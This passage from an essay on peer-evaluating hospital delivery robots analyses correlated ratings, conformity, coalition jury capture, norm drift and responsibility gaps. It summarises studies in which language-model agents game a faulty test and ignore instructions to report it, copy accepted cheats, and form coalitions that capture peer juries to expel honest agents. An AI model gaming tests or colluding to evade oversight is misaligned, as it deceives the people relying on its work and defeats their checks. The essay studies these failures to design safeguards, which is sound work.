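The gap is wider when the robots accuse a peer. Say 2% of passes are breaches, and all five robots rate one pass as a breach. Each independent rating multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, so five of them turn odds of 1 to 49 into 1,024 to 49, a probability of about 95%. Five copies of the same rating multiply the odds by 4 only once, which gives a probability of about 7.5%. An evaluator that treated the copies as independent would assign a probability of about 95% to an accusation that was probably false.

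Real robots would fall somewhere in between. If they shared one judgement on half of all passes and judged the rest independently, a majority of five would be right about 87% of the time. Adding more robots would hardly help, because even a very large fleet could not be right more than 90% of the time.

### Five robots from one maker

Suppose the hospital replaces its three delivery robots with five from a single maker. The maker trained their vision software on very few pictures of wheeled walking frames, and the software mistakes them for meal trolleys. Passing 55 centimetres from a trolley is fine, so all five robots rate passing that close to a patient using a walking frame as acceptable.

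The safeguards against bad raters would mostly fail here. A verifier with the same vision software would confirm the ratings, and the robots' reliability scores would be excellent. Peer prediction would also reward them highly, since each robot's rating predicts the others.

Copies don't share every error, though. Robots watch from different places, so a parked bed that blocks one robot's camera may not block another's. Five copies can together estimate well how far apart the robot and the patient were, and still all be wrong about whether that distance was acceptable.

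Robots with different software can also make the same errors if they copy each other's conduct, follow each other's ratings or vote as a bloc.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how rule-breaking spreads among language models that write code. Its 17 preregistered experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. In the main task, one of the tests for each program contained an error, so correct code always failed it. Agents were told not to write code just to get past a test, and to report any task they couldn't complete. They cheated, for example, by making the program return the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

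When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a shared record of the code its teammates had submitted, where an automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A single accepted cheat had most of the effect:

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
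| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's high figure of 44% is probably due to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated when their instructions included that sentence and they had no teammates' work to look at. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 did. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

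The "accepted" label is a rating, and the experiments show that one wrong rating can do a lot of damage when everyone can read it. Correcting it later helped only partly. The share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated.

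That reviewer ran on the same model as the agents that cheated, so a model can recognise a breach in another agent's work and still commit the same breach itself. This is mildly good news for peer evaluation, because robots that had picked up a bad habit might still rate it correctly in their peers.

Vaid thinks the label works as permission, but the record also gave agents working code for a test they could pass only by cheating. Access to that code probably explains part of the result, since many agents copied even rejected cheats. This matters less on a ward, because a robot doesn't need an example to know how to pass a patient at 30 centimetres.

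Cheating also spread without any labels. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, it rose only to 12%. The spread depends heavily on the task, since none of 3,055 agents cheated on another problem.

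Warnings worked much better before the check had approved anything. With the same warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated after seeing an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% after seeing one labelled as accepted. A hospital should therefore hold back a doubtful pass until someone has checked it, rather than share it and correct it later.

Rejected passes might also be hidden from the program that chooses how a robot moves. The program that rates other robots should still see them, because the agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' study may have forgotten a norm once they stopped seeing breaches of it. Nobody has tested whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops cheating from spreading.

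Outside experiments, it is hard to tell whether agents copied a fault from one another or already shared it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes unwanted behaviour that seems to have spread through a swarm of agents via a message board. The agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been inclined to cheat before they read it. Keeping robots apart would prevent copying but would not remove an inclination they already shared.

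### Agents that follow the majority

Even robots that behave well might adjust their ratings to match everyone else's. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, a news report by Öz (2026), describes a study of this tendency in ten language models. (An earlier version is *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, 2024.) Each agent in a group held one of two meaningless options. One agent at a time saw what all the others had chosen and chose again, with no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree.

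Most models leaned towards the more popular option, and a small lead could grow until the whole group agreed. Llama 3 70B agents could reach agreement in groups of up to about 30, and GPT-4o agents in groups of up to about 80. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached agreement in a group of 1,000, the largest in the study. There was no right option, so these agents weren't making a mistake.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the procedure with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, mostly political and social. They found that one formula described nearly all the choices:

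chance of choosing A = ½ × (1 + tanh[β × (m + h)])

Here m is the share of agents that hold A minus the share that hold B, β is the strength of the majority's influence, and h is the agent's own leaning towards A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to +1.

Suppose that, on the ward, A means "that pass was too close" and B means "that pass was acceptable", with invented values of 2 for β and 0.1 for h. When the other robots are evenly split, a robot chooses "too close" 60% of the time. When nine in ten of the others have chosen "acceptable", it chooses "too close" only 6% of the time. If all the robots keep reconsidering from there, about 96% of them end up at "acceptable", although each one leans towards "too close" on its own.

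A stronger leaning prevents this. For a β of 2, h must be above about 0.27. With h at 0.4, for example, the share choosing "too close" would climb from 10% to 17%, 26%, 42% and then 72% in successive rounds.

With Gemma 3 27B, a group can get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for a small Gemini model and 30% for a small GPT model. De Marzo and colleagues then started groups with 95% of the agents holding the opinion the group would not normally settle on, and the formula predicted well which groups stayed with that opinion.

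Groups could also keep an opinion after the agents that caused it had left. In one case, 35 agents that never changed their opinion moved a group of 50 to the opposite opinion, and the group still held it after those 35 left. If a hospital repaired the robots that had a bad standard, the rest of the fleet might still follow it.

Unlike most of those opinions, the questions in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) had correct answers. The researchers showed 12 open-weight models the answers of seven peers, who all gave the same wrong one. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3% of trials. This rose to 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to another. The last two figures are averages over groups based on arbitrary colours, on model families and on whether the peers were humans or AI systems.

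A lone dissenter didn't help much either. In a classic experiment with people, one ally who gave the correct answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. But when the models' own group was wrong and a member of the other group gave the correct answer, conformity rose to 21.4%. This is worrying for a ward where four robots from one maker fail to recognise a walking frame and a fifth, from another maker, identifies it correctly. However, the effect of model family on its own was weaker. Asking the models to reason before they answered removed most of the group effects and halved the basic rate of conformity, to 6.7%.

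Newer models also conform. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six of them, including GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models, to choose a word to fill a gap in a sentence. They asked each question 100 times without showing other answers, and 100 times after listing answers from invented participants who all preferred a word the model chose less often.

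With ten participants, the models shifted towards that word by an average of 49 percentage points if they sometimes wrote it unprompted, but hardly at all if its meaning was clearly different. One participant was enough for a shift of 22 points, and ten had little more effect than five. Robots like these wouldn't approve a collision because their peers did, but they would follow their peers' judgement of a pass at 55 centimetres, the kind of borderline case where a hospital needs separate opinions.

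Discussion can hide remaining disagreement. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents with private doubts talked in groups where 80% of members privately held the opposing view. Afterwards, they underestimated that opposition by 14 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing an instruction to fit in reduced conformity by 14 points on average but did not eliminate it.

### When a coalition controls the jury

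Robots can also give the same wrong verdict on purpose. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) reports on a Google DeepMind paper, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, in which 100 agents, most of them running Gemini 4 models, worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. The conjectures were written in Lean 4, a language that lets software check whether a proof is valid. DeepMind ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions.

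When the agents had no means of enforcement, 44% to 50% of all proofs were fraudulent. When they could review one another's work and impose sanctions, they retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender without punishing any honest agents, even though nobody had specifically told them to watch each other.

Peer sanctioning failed when a dishonest coalition made up about half of the system, because the coalition could take over the juries that decided on sanctions and use them to remove honest agents. Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeover better.

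This is probably because a jury drawn at random from the peers contains, on average, the same share of coalition members as the whole group. The table shows how often a coalition would hold a majority on such a jury if the group is large.

| Coalition's share of the group | Jury of 5 | Jury of 15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |

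A larger jury gives good protection against a small coalition, makes no difference when the coalition is half the group, and helps the coalition when it is more than half. Expulsions then change the pool from which the next jury is drawn. If a coalition of 50 in a group of 100 gets ten honest agents expelled, its share rises to 56%, and it controls 60% of the juries of five.

A coalition can't gain seats on an independent jury by recruiting members or expelling opponents, so it would have to corrupt the jurors themselves. But everything then depends on the jurors. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) tested a central host in a simulated society of AI agents. When the organisation that ran the host cheated, the host let through 71 crimes by that organisation's agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of the organisation's false reports against innocent agents.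 A shared record that each party verified for itself still protected the parties.

Robots in a hospital could act as a coalition without planning to. If six of ten come from one maker, and an update makes those six rate every delay to themselves as a breach, they form a majority as soon as the update is installed. For the same reason, a maker should not run the evaluator that judges its own robots.

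### Keeping the ratings separate

Buying robots from several makers helps with the problem of shared software only if the evaluator counts votes so that no single maker controls the majority. With three robots from one maker and two from another, a simple majority always goes to the first maker, and accuracy stays at 80%. With three makers and one vote each, accuracy rises to about 90%, provided that their errors are independent.

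Robots from different makers may not make mistakes independently, since two makers can buy the same vision software or train on the same pictures. A hospital can check by having the robots rate recordings that nurses have already judged. If two robots are each wrong on 20% of recordings and their mistakes are independent, both should be wrong on about 4%, whereas two identical robots would both be wrong on 20%.

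Private ratings are easy to set up and directly address conformity, because each robot sends its rating to the evaluator before it sees anyone else's. tokenfeed's *ai agents get a constitution before they need one* reports a simulation in which hiding votes until every agent had voted raised precision by more than 8 percentage points. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) instead proposes a devil's advocate, but the results of Soffer and colleagues suggest that a lone dissenter can backfire. It would also make sense to hide the identity of each robot's maker from the other robots.

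If robots share what they saw before any of them judges, as suggested earlier, the shared map can also spread one camera's error. A reasonable compromise is for robots to send a private rating first, then share their observations without verdicts, and then rate again. The evaluator would keep both ratings and could see how many robots had changed theirs.

Random selection stops robots from choosing which cases they judge, so a coalition couldn't volunteer for every case against its own members. As the table shows, random selection fails once the coalition approaches half of the group, and it doesn't help if all the candidates run the same software. A ward with three robots also has hardly any raters to choose from. Robots elsewhere in the hospital could rate a recording, although they would know less about the ward.

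Outside checks matter most, because only someone who doesn't share a mistake can reveal it. They have to include passes that no robot complained about. In the example of the wheeled walking frames, a nurse who reviewed only complaints would never see the problem, because no robot would have complained about it.

If the robots wrongly accept one pass in 100 and nurses review 20 randomly chosen passes a day, the nurses have an 18% chance of seeing at least one of these cases on a given day and a 76% chance within a week. They could find one sooner by reviewing more passes of people with walking aids, but only if someone had already thought to check them. After seeing a case, a nurse would still have to recognise it as part of a pattern.

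### From language models to robots

The calculations about independence apply to any rater, but the measured rates of copying and conformity apply to language models reading text. Those rates vary widely even among language models. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat that Luna copied almost every time.

A robot that calculates its rating from distance and speed, without reading other robots' ratings, can't conform to them. A robot may conform if it uses a language model to interpret a scene and reads its peers' ratings first, or if it trains on its peers' behaviour. Many proposals for learning norms from peers depend on one of these methods.

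Honest agents also had no way to succeed at Vaid's programming task. A hospital could easily put robots in the same position by accident, with a delivery schedule that leaves no time to give patients 80 centimetres of space. A note saying that the test was faulty cut the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated from 86% to 44%. The hospital could do better by changing the schedule.

The DeepMind result is probably the hardest to transfer because those agents worked with proofs, which software can check and agents can retract. No software can reliably determine whether a patient felt crowded, and a robot can't undo the fright it causes by passing someone.

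## Whether agreement among robots makes a norm acceptable

A fleet's robots could report honestly, judge independently and agree completely on how to treat patients, and still treat them badly. Shaw and colleagues argue that the robots' agreement would be enough to make the norm acceptable, and several steps of their argument are hard to dismiss.

### The argument from convergence

Put as strongly as possible, it goes like this:

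1. Detailed moral rules come from a society and have meaning only within it. Nobody can prove that an act is right in general, only that it is right by some particular standard.
2. Nobody should hold a machine to a higher standard than a person. People don't have to prove how they acquired their principles, or that they will never do wrong.
3. The robots learn from human examples before they start work, so they begin with human principles.
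4. Robots that learn from one another converge on a common standard.
5. It is therefore enough to show that they converge.

Shaw and colleagues deny only that detailed moral laws exist independently of a society, and they add in a footnote that morality may still be objective in other ways. They also argue that a hospital could not prove that a robot would never do wrong, because it would have to predict everything the robot might learn and every situation it might meet. A hospital that required such proof would keep using human porters, who also sometimes crowd patients.

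### Which group counts

If moral rules belong to a group, it matters which group. The mathematics of convergence is about the robots in the network, but patients, nurses and visitors have to live with the result. Shaw and colleagues want a population of machines to largely follow the moral laws of its society. On a ward, that society consists mostly of people, so robots could agree perfectly with one another and still fail to meet that aim.

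Shaw and colleagues could reply that their network can include people, so a robot could learn from how a nurse passes a patient, just as it learns from another robot. But a nurse who passes at 50 centimetres can smile and offer an arm, so the nurse's distance is a poor guide for a robot. Patients who walk slowly rarely overtake anyone, so they would supply hardly any examples of a norm that affects them most. The robots would also trust each person according to how well that person's conduct matched the robots' own standard.

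The paper describes the robots as following Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could will everyone to follow. But convergence shows only that every robot follows a principle, not that it could will everyone to do so. A robot will never need a walking frame, so it would lose nothing if "hurry anyone who is slow" became universal. A person trying to will the same principle would have to consider being old one day.

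### Whether machines deserve the same leniency

A nurse with a bad habit affects only the patients on that nurse's shifts, and colleagues with better habits partly make up for it. But if 200 robots share a bad standard and each passes 25 patients a day, the standard affects 5,000 passes on its first day, and no robot behaves differently enough to make up for the problem or reveal it.

People also work under pressures that robots lack. A nurse who frightens a patient may feel ashamed, apologise, or face discipline. These pressures are part of why hospitals can tolerate staff with imperfect principles. Low ratings can change what a robot does, but they can't protect patients from conduct that all the raters approve of.

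Scale also has advantages, since a hospital can correct 200 robots overnight, much faster than it could change the habits of 200 nurses. So copying a standard to many robots probably justifies stricter checks beforehand, but it doesn't require every robot to behave better than every nurse.

Shaw and colleagues would also give machines time to learn before requiring them to behave acceptably. Hospitals give trainees time to learn too, but under a supervisor who can step in.

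A bigger problem with comparing robots to people is that agreement doesn't excuse people either. If a nurse hurried a patient into a fall, "everyone on this ward does it" would be a poor defence, and might lead to an investigation of the whole ward. Even if we hold robots to no higher standard than people, we should reject the same defence for them, so agreement among robots isn't enough to make a norm acceptable.

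### How long the human examples last

Shaw and colleagues expect the human examples to keep the robots within the range of human principles. But the robots keep learning from each other, and rare lessons can be lost as they do.

Suppose that each new robot learns from 100 passes by the robot it replaces, and that one patient in 100 uses a walking frame. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of those passes involves a frame, in which case the new robot never sees that patients with frames are given 80 centimetres, and it leaves everyone 50. The exception therefore has a 63% chance of being passed on at each replacement, and only about a 10% chance of lasting through five. It can be lost even if no robot makes a false report or a wrong rating.

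*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) recounts a more general result that Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007. If learners follow Bayes' rule and each learns from the one before, the chain ends up at the learners' built-in assumptions, whatever the first one learned. This may happen quickly. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) describes a simple model with n possible languages, in which learners stop learning anything new after a number of rounds that grows no faster than log n × log log n. Going from a million possible languages to a trillion makes that expression only about 2.5 times larger.

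Guo and colleagues tested the idea on two small language models over ten generations. In each generation, they trained the same base model on text written by the previous generation, then measured how systematically the form of sentences matched their meaning. When the chain started with ordinary text, the score peaked at 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When it started with artificially regular text, the score rose slightly from 0.52 and then fell to 0.33, almost the same final score despite the very different starting material. A hospital that ran a short trial might see only the early improvement.

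Keeping the 70% of text in each generation that scored best on tests such as answering questions from the text prevented the decline, but keeping a random 70% didn't. The experiment was about language, not conduct, but it suggests that robots should learn from passes that went well for the patient rather than from whatever passes their peers made.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a society of agents can't keep learning, stay isolated and remain safe all at once. They start from the claim that agents can never gain information about the human standard if each update depends only on the agents' current state. The agents also lose the information they already have, because each round of learning uses a limited sample, which misses rare cases such as the walking frames. A ward is isolated in this sense only if the hospital ignores its patients and staff,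 so the result is mainly a reason to keep listening to them.

What people reward also matters. In the mathematical model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), AI systems that people have aligned can quickly lose ground once human control ends if people keep benefiting aligned and self-directed systems alike. This happens faster when more generations of AI pass within one human generation. A hospital that always reordered the fastest delivery robots could unintentionally have a similar effect.

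Freezing the human examples would cause a different problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulated people paired with personal AI assistants as circumstances changed. When the strength of alignment stayed fixed, people and groups could get stuck with outdated values.

Reaching agreement can also move agents away from their initial judgements. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six language models moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Each model rated the harmful act from 1 to 7, alone and after six rounds of discussion with one or two copies of itself. When the harm was direct and personal, all six rated it more acceptable in a group, although for GPT-4.1 the change was clear only in groups of three. When the harm was indirect, the ratings did not change significantly.

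Discussion moved these identical copies away from the view that each held alone, which averaging their views could not have done. Human groups shift in the same direction because they become more sensitive to consequences, whereas the models became less sensitive to norms or more impartial, depending on the model. A mild example of burdening one person to benefit several is hurrying one slow patient so that ten others get lunch on time. The group's view isn't necessarily worse, but a hospital that tested one robot by itself would not know about it.

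### What convergence shows

Agents can converge just as well when no option is correct. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 language-model agents meet in random pairs. Each agent picked one of ten letters, gaining points if its partner picked the same one and losing points otherwise. It remembered its last five meetings and didn't know that it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models, the whole population had settled on one letter by round 15. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

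Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference at the start. The preference came from how agents reacted to early successes and failures. In one test, agents repeated their choice 99.4% of the time after a successful first meeting and switched 97.3% of the time after a failed one. Once a letter had won, the population kept it indefinitely. Robots on a ward could settle on a passing distance in much the same way, and their agreement would not show whether that distance suits patients or just happened to win early.

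Agreement can still be evidence if the robots reach it independently. Shaw and colleagues want several robots to explore moral questions from different perspectives. If robots on separate wards each learned from their own patients and all arrived at about 80 centimetres, that would be a good reason to take the figure seriously. But the consensus equation moves the robots' answers closer together whether or not their experience supports the same answer. A hospital that wanted the evidence would have to prevent the robots from influencing one another until each had reached its own answer.

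### A fleet that hurries slow patients

A fleet of robots might learn to drive up close behind slow patients. Most of the patients speed up or step aside, deliveries arrive earlier, and all the robots rate one another highly. Like robots that all pass at 30 centimetres in a ward, this fleet can have all four qualities that Shaw and colleagues ask for, and its norm is acceptable by the argument from convergence.

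Starting the robots from human examples might not prevent this, because busy staff sometimes hurry patients. The examples could already contain the habit, and the influence of better examples could fade. A defender could accept the conclusion and say that "acceptable" just means "accepted by the fleet". The hospital would then have to ask separately whether to let the fleet behave like this, which was its original question.

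Hurrying patients seems fine, however, if the ward is for rehabilitation, the patients have asked for something to make them walk faster, and a physiotherapist has checked that it is safe. The robots drive and rate exactly as before, so their agreement can't explain why hurrying patients seems acceptable in only one of the two cases. The difference comes from the patients' wishes and safety.

### A robot that waits

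On the ordinary ward, one robot stays two metres behind a slow patient until the patient reaches a door. The robots behind it lose time, give it low ratings and learn less and less from it. The argument from convergence implies that this robot is wrong today but would become right if the others copied it, even though the patient's interests would not change.

A robot that behaves unlike all the others in its fleet is often faulty. For example, a sticking brake would make a robot hang back. Disapproval from the other robots is therefore a good reason for somebody to check the robot, but a vote among them wouldn't settle whether its behaviour is acceptable.

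A dissenting robot might eventually change the group's norm if it found allies. Ashery and colleagues took populations of agents that had settled on one letter and added agents that always used another. Once there were enough of these committed agents, everyone switched. The number needed depended on which letter was established. In earlier experiments with people, the threshold was about 25% of the group. Enough robots with sticking brakes could presumably have the same effect, so a change of norm doesn't show that the new norm is better.

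People can easily confuse what is commonly done, what a group approves of and what is right. The robots' ratings bear on each of these differently:

| Claim about hurrying patients | What would show it | Can the robots' ratings show it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robots here commonly do it | Movement logs | Only roughly, since robots rate only what they see |
| The fleet approves of it | Many robots' ratings | Yes, if they are honest and independent |
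| People on the ward approve of it | What patients and staff say and do | Only through signs that people taught the robots to notice |
| It is right | Reasons that take the patients' interests seriously | No, though they can point to cases worth examining |

Even the approval of everyone on the ward wouldn't make hurrying right. Patients who have spent weeks being hurried may stop expecting anything else.

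### Learning what people will accept

Rolf and Crook (2016), in *What if*, propose that robots learn ethics much as people do, through the reactions of those around them. Their proposal concerns future robots that set goals nobody programmed. For example, an owner might send a household robot to get cash from a bank machine. Because the robot is allowed to pick up anything its owner wants at home, it might have no concept of property and steal the money.

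Rolf and Crook doubt that designers could write rules for such cases in advance. Simple rules fail when every option does some harm, and the rules in a long list start to conflict with each other. The rules may also reflect the designers' preferences instead of those of the people who meet the robot. Rolf and Crook would therefore give the robot a need for social acceptance, along with empathy, obedience and self-centred motives such as avoiding pain. Before adopting a goal, the robot would predict the result's value by all these measures. It might bake a cake because it expects its owner to be grateful, and avoid conduct that would drive people away.

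Learning from people's reactions is better than relying on agreement among robots, because people then help shape the standard. It could also teach a robot things that nobody thought to write down, much as a good nurse probably learned how to walk past an anxious patient.

A robot that seeks acceptance will learn whatever its community accepts, including injustice. Rolf and Crook admit this, citing Stanley Milgram's experiment, in which people followed orders to give others what they believed were painful electric shocks, and the Stanford prison experiment, in which volunteers playing guards mistreated volunteers playing prisoners. They conclude that people may have to accept human-like failings in robots with human-like autonomy. Delivery robots have nothing like that autonomy, so a hospital can't use this argument to excuse their failings.

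In another of their examples, a robot notices that the neighbours' barking dog annoys its owner and silences the dog, perhaps by killing it. A nurse who is behind schedule could also unintentionally teach a robot to hurry patients by looking pleased when a delivery comes early. The robot sees the staff every day but each patient for perhaps a week, so it would get more practice at pleasing the staff. Empathy might hold it back, since a patient's fear doesn't depend on what the nurse thinks. But somebody would have to decide how to weigh empathy against acceptance.

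### Bargaining over a code of conduct

Agents could also negotiate their norms openly. Nallur and Collier (2019), in *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*, propose a tournament in which software agents play many different games, perhaps 100 rounds of one and then 100 of another. Each agent can simulate the consequences of its actions, recognise agents it has met before and propose rules of behaviour, which the others accept or reject. A code of conduct survives from game to game if it helps the agents that follow it. A code that most agents hold at the end is the society's ethics. Nallur and Collier described the design before they had results.

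The proposal that robots learn norms from peer evaluation draws on two philosophers. David Hume thought that people become aware of good and evil through feelings of approval and disapproval when they consider conduct from a sensitive and unbiased point of view. David Gauthier argued that rational agents can agree to limit their own behaviour because they all gain from it. The proposal is attractive because agents from different makers could find rules that no single designer imposed, and change them later.

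Negotiation between agents leaves out Hume's unbiased point of view, because each agent bargains for its own benefit. Nallur and Collier also expect negotiating strength to affect the outcome. Two delivery robots that sensibly agree to take turns at a lift could just as sensibly agree not to wait for patients, who have nothing to offer them and no place in the negotiation.

Nallur and Collier recognise that the agents might settle on a stable code that people would dislike. They suggest a formal grammar that makes certain codes impossible to express. People would have to write that grammar, so designers would still set the limits on what robots may do to patients.

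### Averaging what people want

Asking the people on the ward would avoid some of these problems, but the hospital would then have to combine their answers. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a method that other researchers had proposed for self-driving cars. The method represents each person's preferences as a list of weights for features of an outcome, then averages the weights across people. The car picks the option that scores highest under the averaged weights.

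In their model, a population has a majority and a minority, and everyone within a group wants the same thing. The angle φ between the two vectors measures how much the groups disagree, from 0° for complete agreement to 180° for complete opposition. If the minority makes up a share α of the population, the average lies at an angle γ from the majority's vector:

tan γ = α × sin φ ÷ (1 − α + α × cos φ)

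The minority gets its way in γ ÷ φ of the disputed cases. Say a quarter of patients want robots to pass slowly and leave plenty of room, while the rest care more about prompt deliveries:

| Angle between the groups | Disputed cases that go the minority's way |
| --- | --- |
| 60° | 23% |
| 90° | 20% |
| 120° | 16% |
| 150° | 9% |

A quarter of the patients always get less than a quarter of the decisions, and their share shrinks as the disagreement grows.

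The minority does even worse if people exaggerate. When the two groups' vectors are 90° apart, the majority can report a vector turned about 19.5° further away from the minority's. The average then points exactly where the majority wanted, and the minority wins no disputes. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups reach a stable outcome, in which neither can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute.

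Taking the median of each weight removes the reason to exaggerate, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Another method picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. It gives the minority its full 25% share on average, and nobody gains by lying. But critics object that it leaves too much to chance, and a patient with a walking frame, who needs enough room every time, would get it only one time in four.

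The hospital can often use more than one norm. For example, a separate distance for people with walking frames gives both groups what they want in most passes. When a conflict remains, Feffer and colleagues recommend discussion between the groups as well as better voting methods. Through discussion, the staff might learn why some patients are afraid, which they couldn't learn from an average.

### Giving priority to the worst off

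Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, argue that a norm's existence doesn't show that it ought to exist. Agents that learn only from what others do or prefer may pass on unfair norms. Their RAWL·E agents instead follow the philosopher John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off member as well off as possible.

Four simulated agents each tend a garden plot, and some plots grow more berries than others. An agent loses health at every step, gains some by eating a berry, and can throw berries to the others. A RAWL·E agent gets 0.4 points when it improves the position of the worst-off agent and loses 0.4 when it could have done so but didn't. Woodgate and colleagues compared these agents with ordinary learners over 2,000 runs. Both kinds earned points for throwing berries, and the RAWL·E agents earned slightly less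 than the ordinary learners for gathering and eating them.

| Average result | Ordinary agents | RAWL·E agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Inequality of well-being (0 is equal) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |

Well-being here means how long an agent could survive on its health and its stored berries. The difference in the minimum number of berries eaten wasn't statistically significant, but the other three differences were. The RAWL·E agents more often used norms such as throwing a berry when they were healthy and a neighbour was doing badly. Helping the worst off also raised the total in this small world.

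Such a rule would handle the fleet that hurries patients much better than an average would. In the earlier example of signals between robots, nine waiting robots could outweigh one crossing patient under an average. If the robots instead gave priority to whoever was worst off, and that was the patient, the number of waiting robots wouldn't matter.

But RAWL·E agents can see exactly how well every other agent is doing, and no robot can measure a patient's well-being that precisely. The worst-off person may also be out of sight. If somebody upstairs is in severe pain and waiting for the medicine the robot is carrying, the same principle might require it to hurry past the patient with the frame.

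Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about ethical principles and that a principle can have results that seem wrong. Choosing a principle is a moral decision, and so is deciding whose well-being counts. In the simulation, only the well-being of the four agents counts. If a hospital used the same program and listed only its robots, the robots would look after whichever of them was furthest behind schedule.

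## Who answers for a norm that robots learned

Suppose the medicine robot overtakes a patient with a walking frame, leaving a gap of 60 centimetres, and the patient flinches, falls and breaks a hip. The robot worked as intended, because 60 centimetres was the fleet's standard for people with walking frames, but no person had chosen that distance. The hospital had set the standard at 80 centimetres a year earlier. The other robots then rated closer passes well because most patients kept walking and deliveries arrived sooner, and the central evaluator approved 20 cuts of 1 centimetre each.

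Several organisations contributed to the accident. In this invented case, an outside company operates the evaluator.

| Who | What they did | What they could have done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maker of the medicine robot | Built a robot that accepts new passing distances | Made it refuse any distance below a fixed minimum |
| Makers of the other robots | Wrote rating software that treats a patient who keeps walking as content | Tested the software with people who use walking frames |
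| Hospital | Let the fleet learn, and praised fast deliveries | Kept 80 centimetres, or reviewed the standard every month |
| Operator of the evaluator | Compared each new distance only with the previous one | Compared it with the original 80 |

The makers, the hospital and the operator each have an excuse. The medicine robot's maker never saw the ward, and the other makers' robots never touched the patient. The hospital relied on specialists, and the operator never approved a change of more than a centimetre.

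### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that in cases like this there may be nobody who can justly be held responsible. The argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual settles who had control. If the machine works as the manual describes, the operator is responsible for what happens. If it doesn't, the maker is.
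3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible.

Matthias describes a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping, then runs into a small child, and asks whether the maker is responsible, or the parents who switched it on, or nobody. Better engineering would not remove the problem, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Even if 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, that doesn't settle who is responsible when one fails.

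Peer evaluation makes the third step more convincing. The medicine robot changed its distance because of ratings from other companies' robots, and those ratings were even harder for its maker to predict than the robot's own experience.

### What people still controlled

People chose to let the fleet learn, decided what the robots would treat as a bad sign, and set no lower limit, even though nobody chose 60 centimetres itself. Matthias accepts in a footnote that a maker might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings, but adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. That is a fair point for many tasks, but on this ward the hospital could have kept the distance at 80 centimetres, so whoever preferred a learned distance should be able to explain why.

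The fleet's standard was also easy to check. Matthias contrasts neural networks, whose knowledge people can only infer from behaviour, with programs that store explicit rules, which people can read and correct. A passing distance of 60 centimetres is an explicit rule, even if the process that produced it was obscure. If a hospital requires the evaluator to state every learned norm as an explicit rule, the hospital keeps some of the control that, under the argument's assumptions, it has lost.

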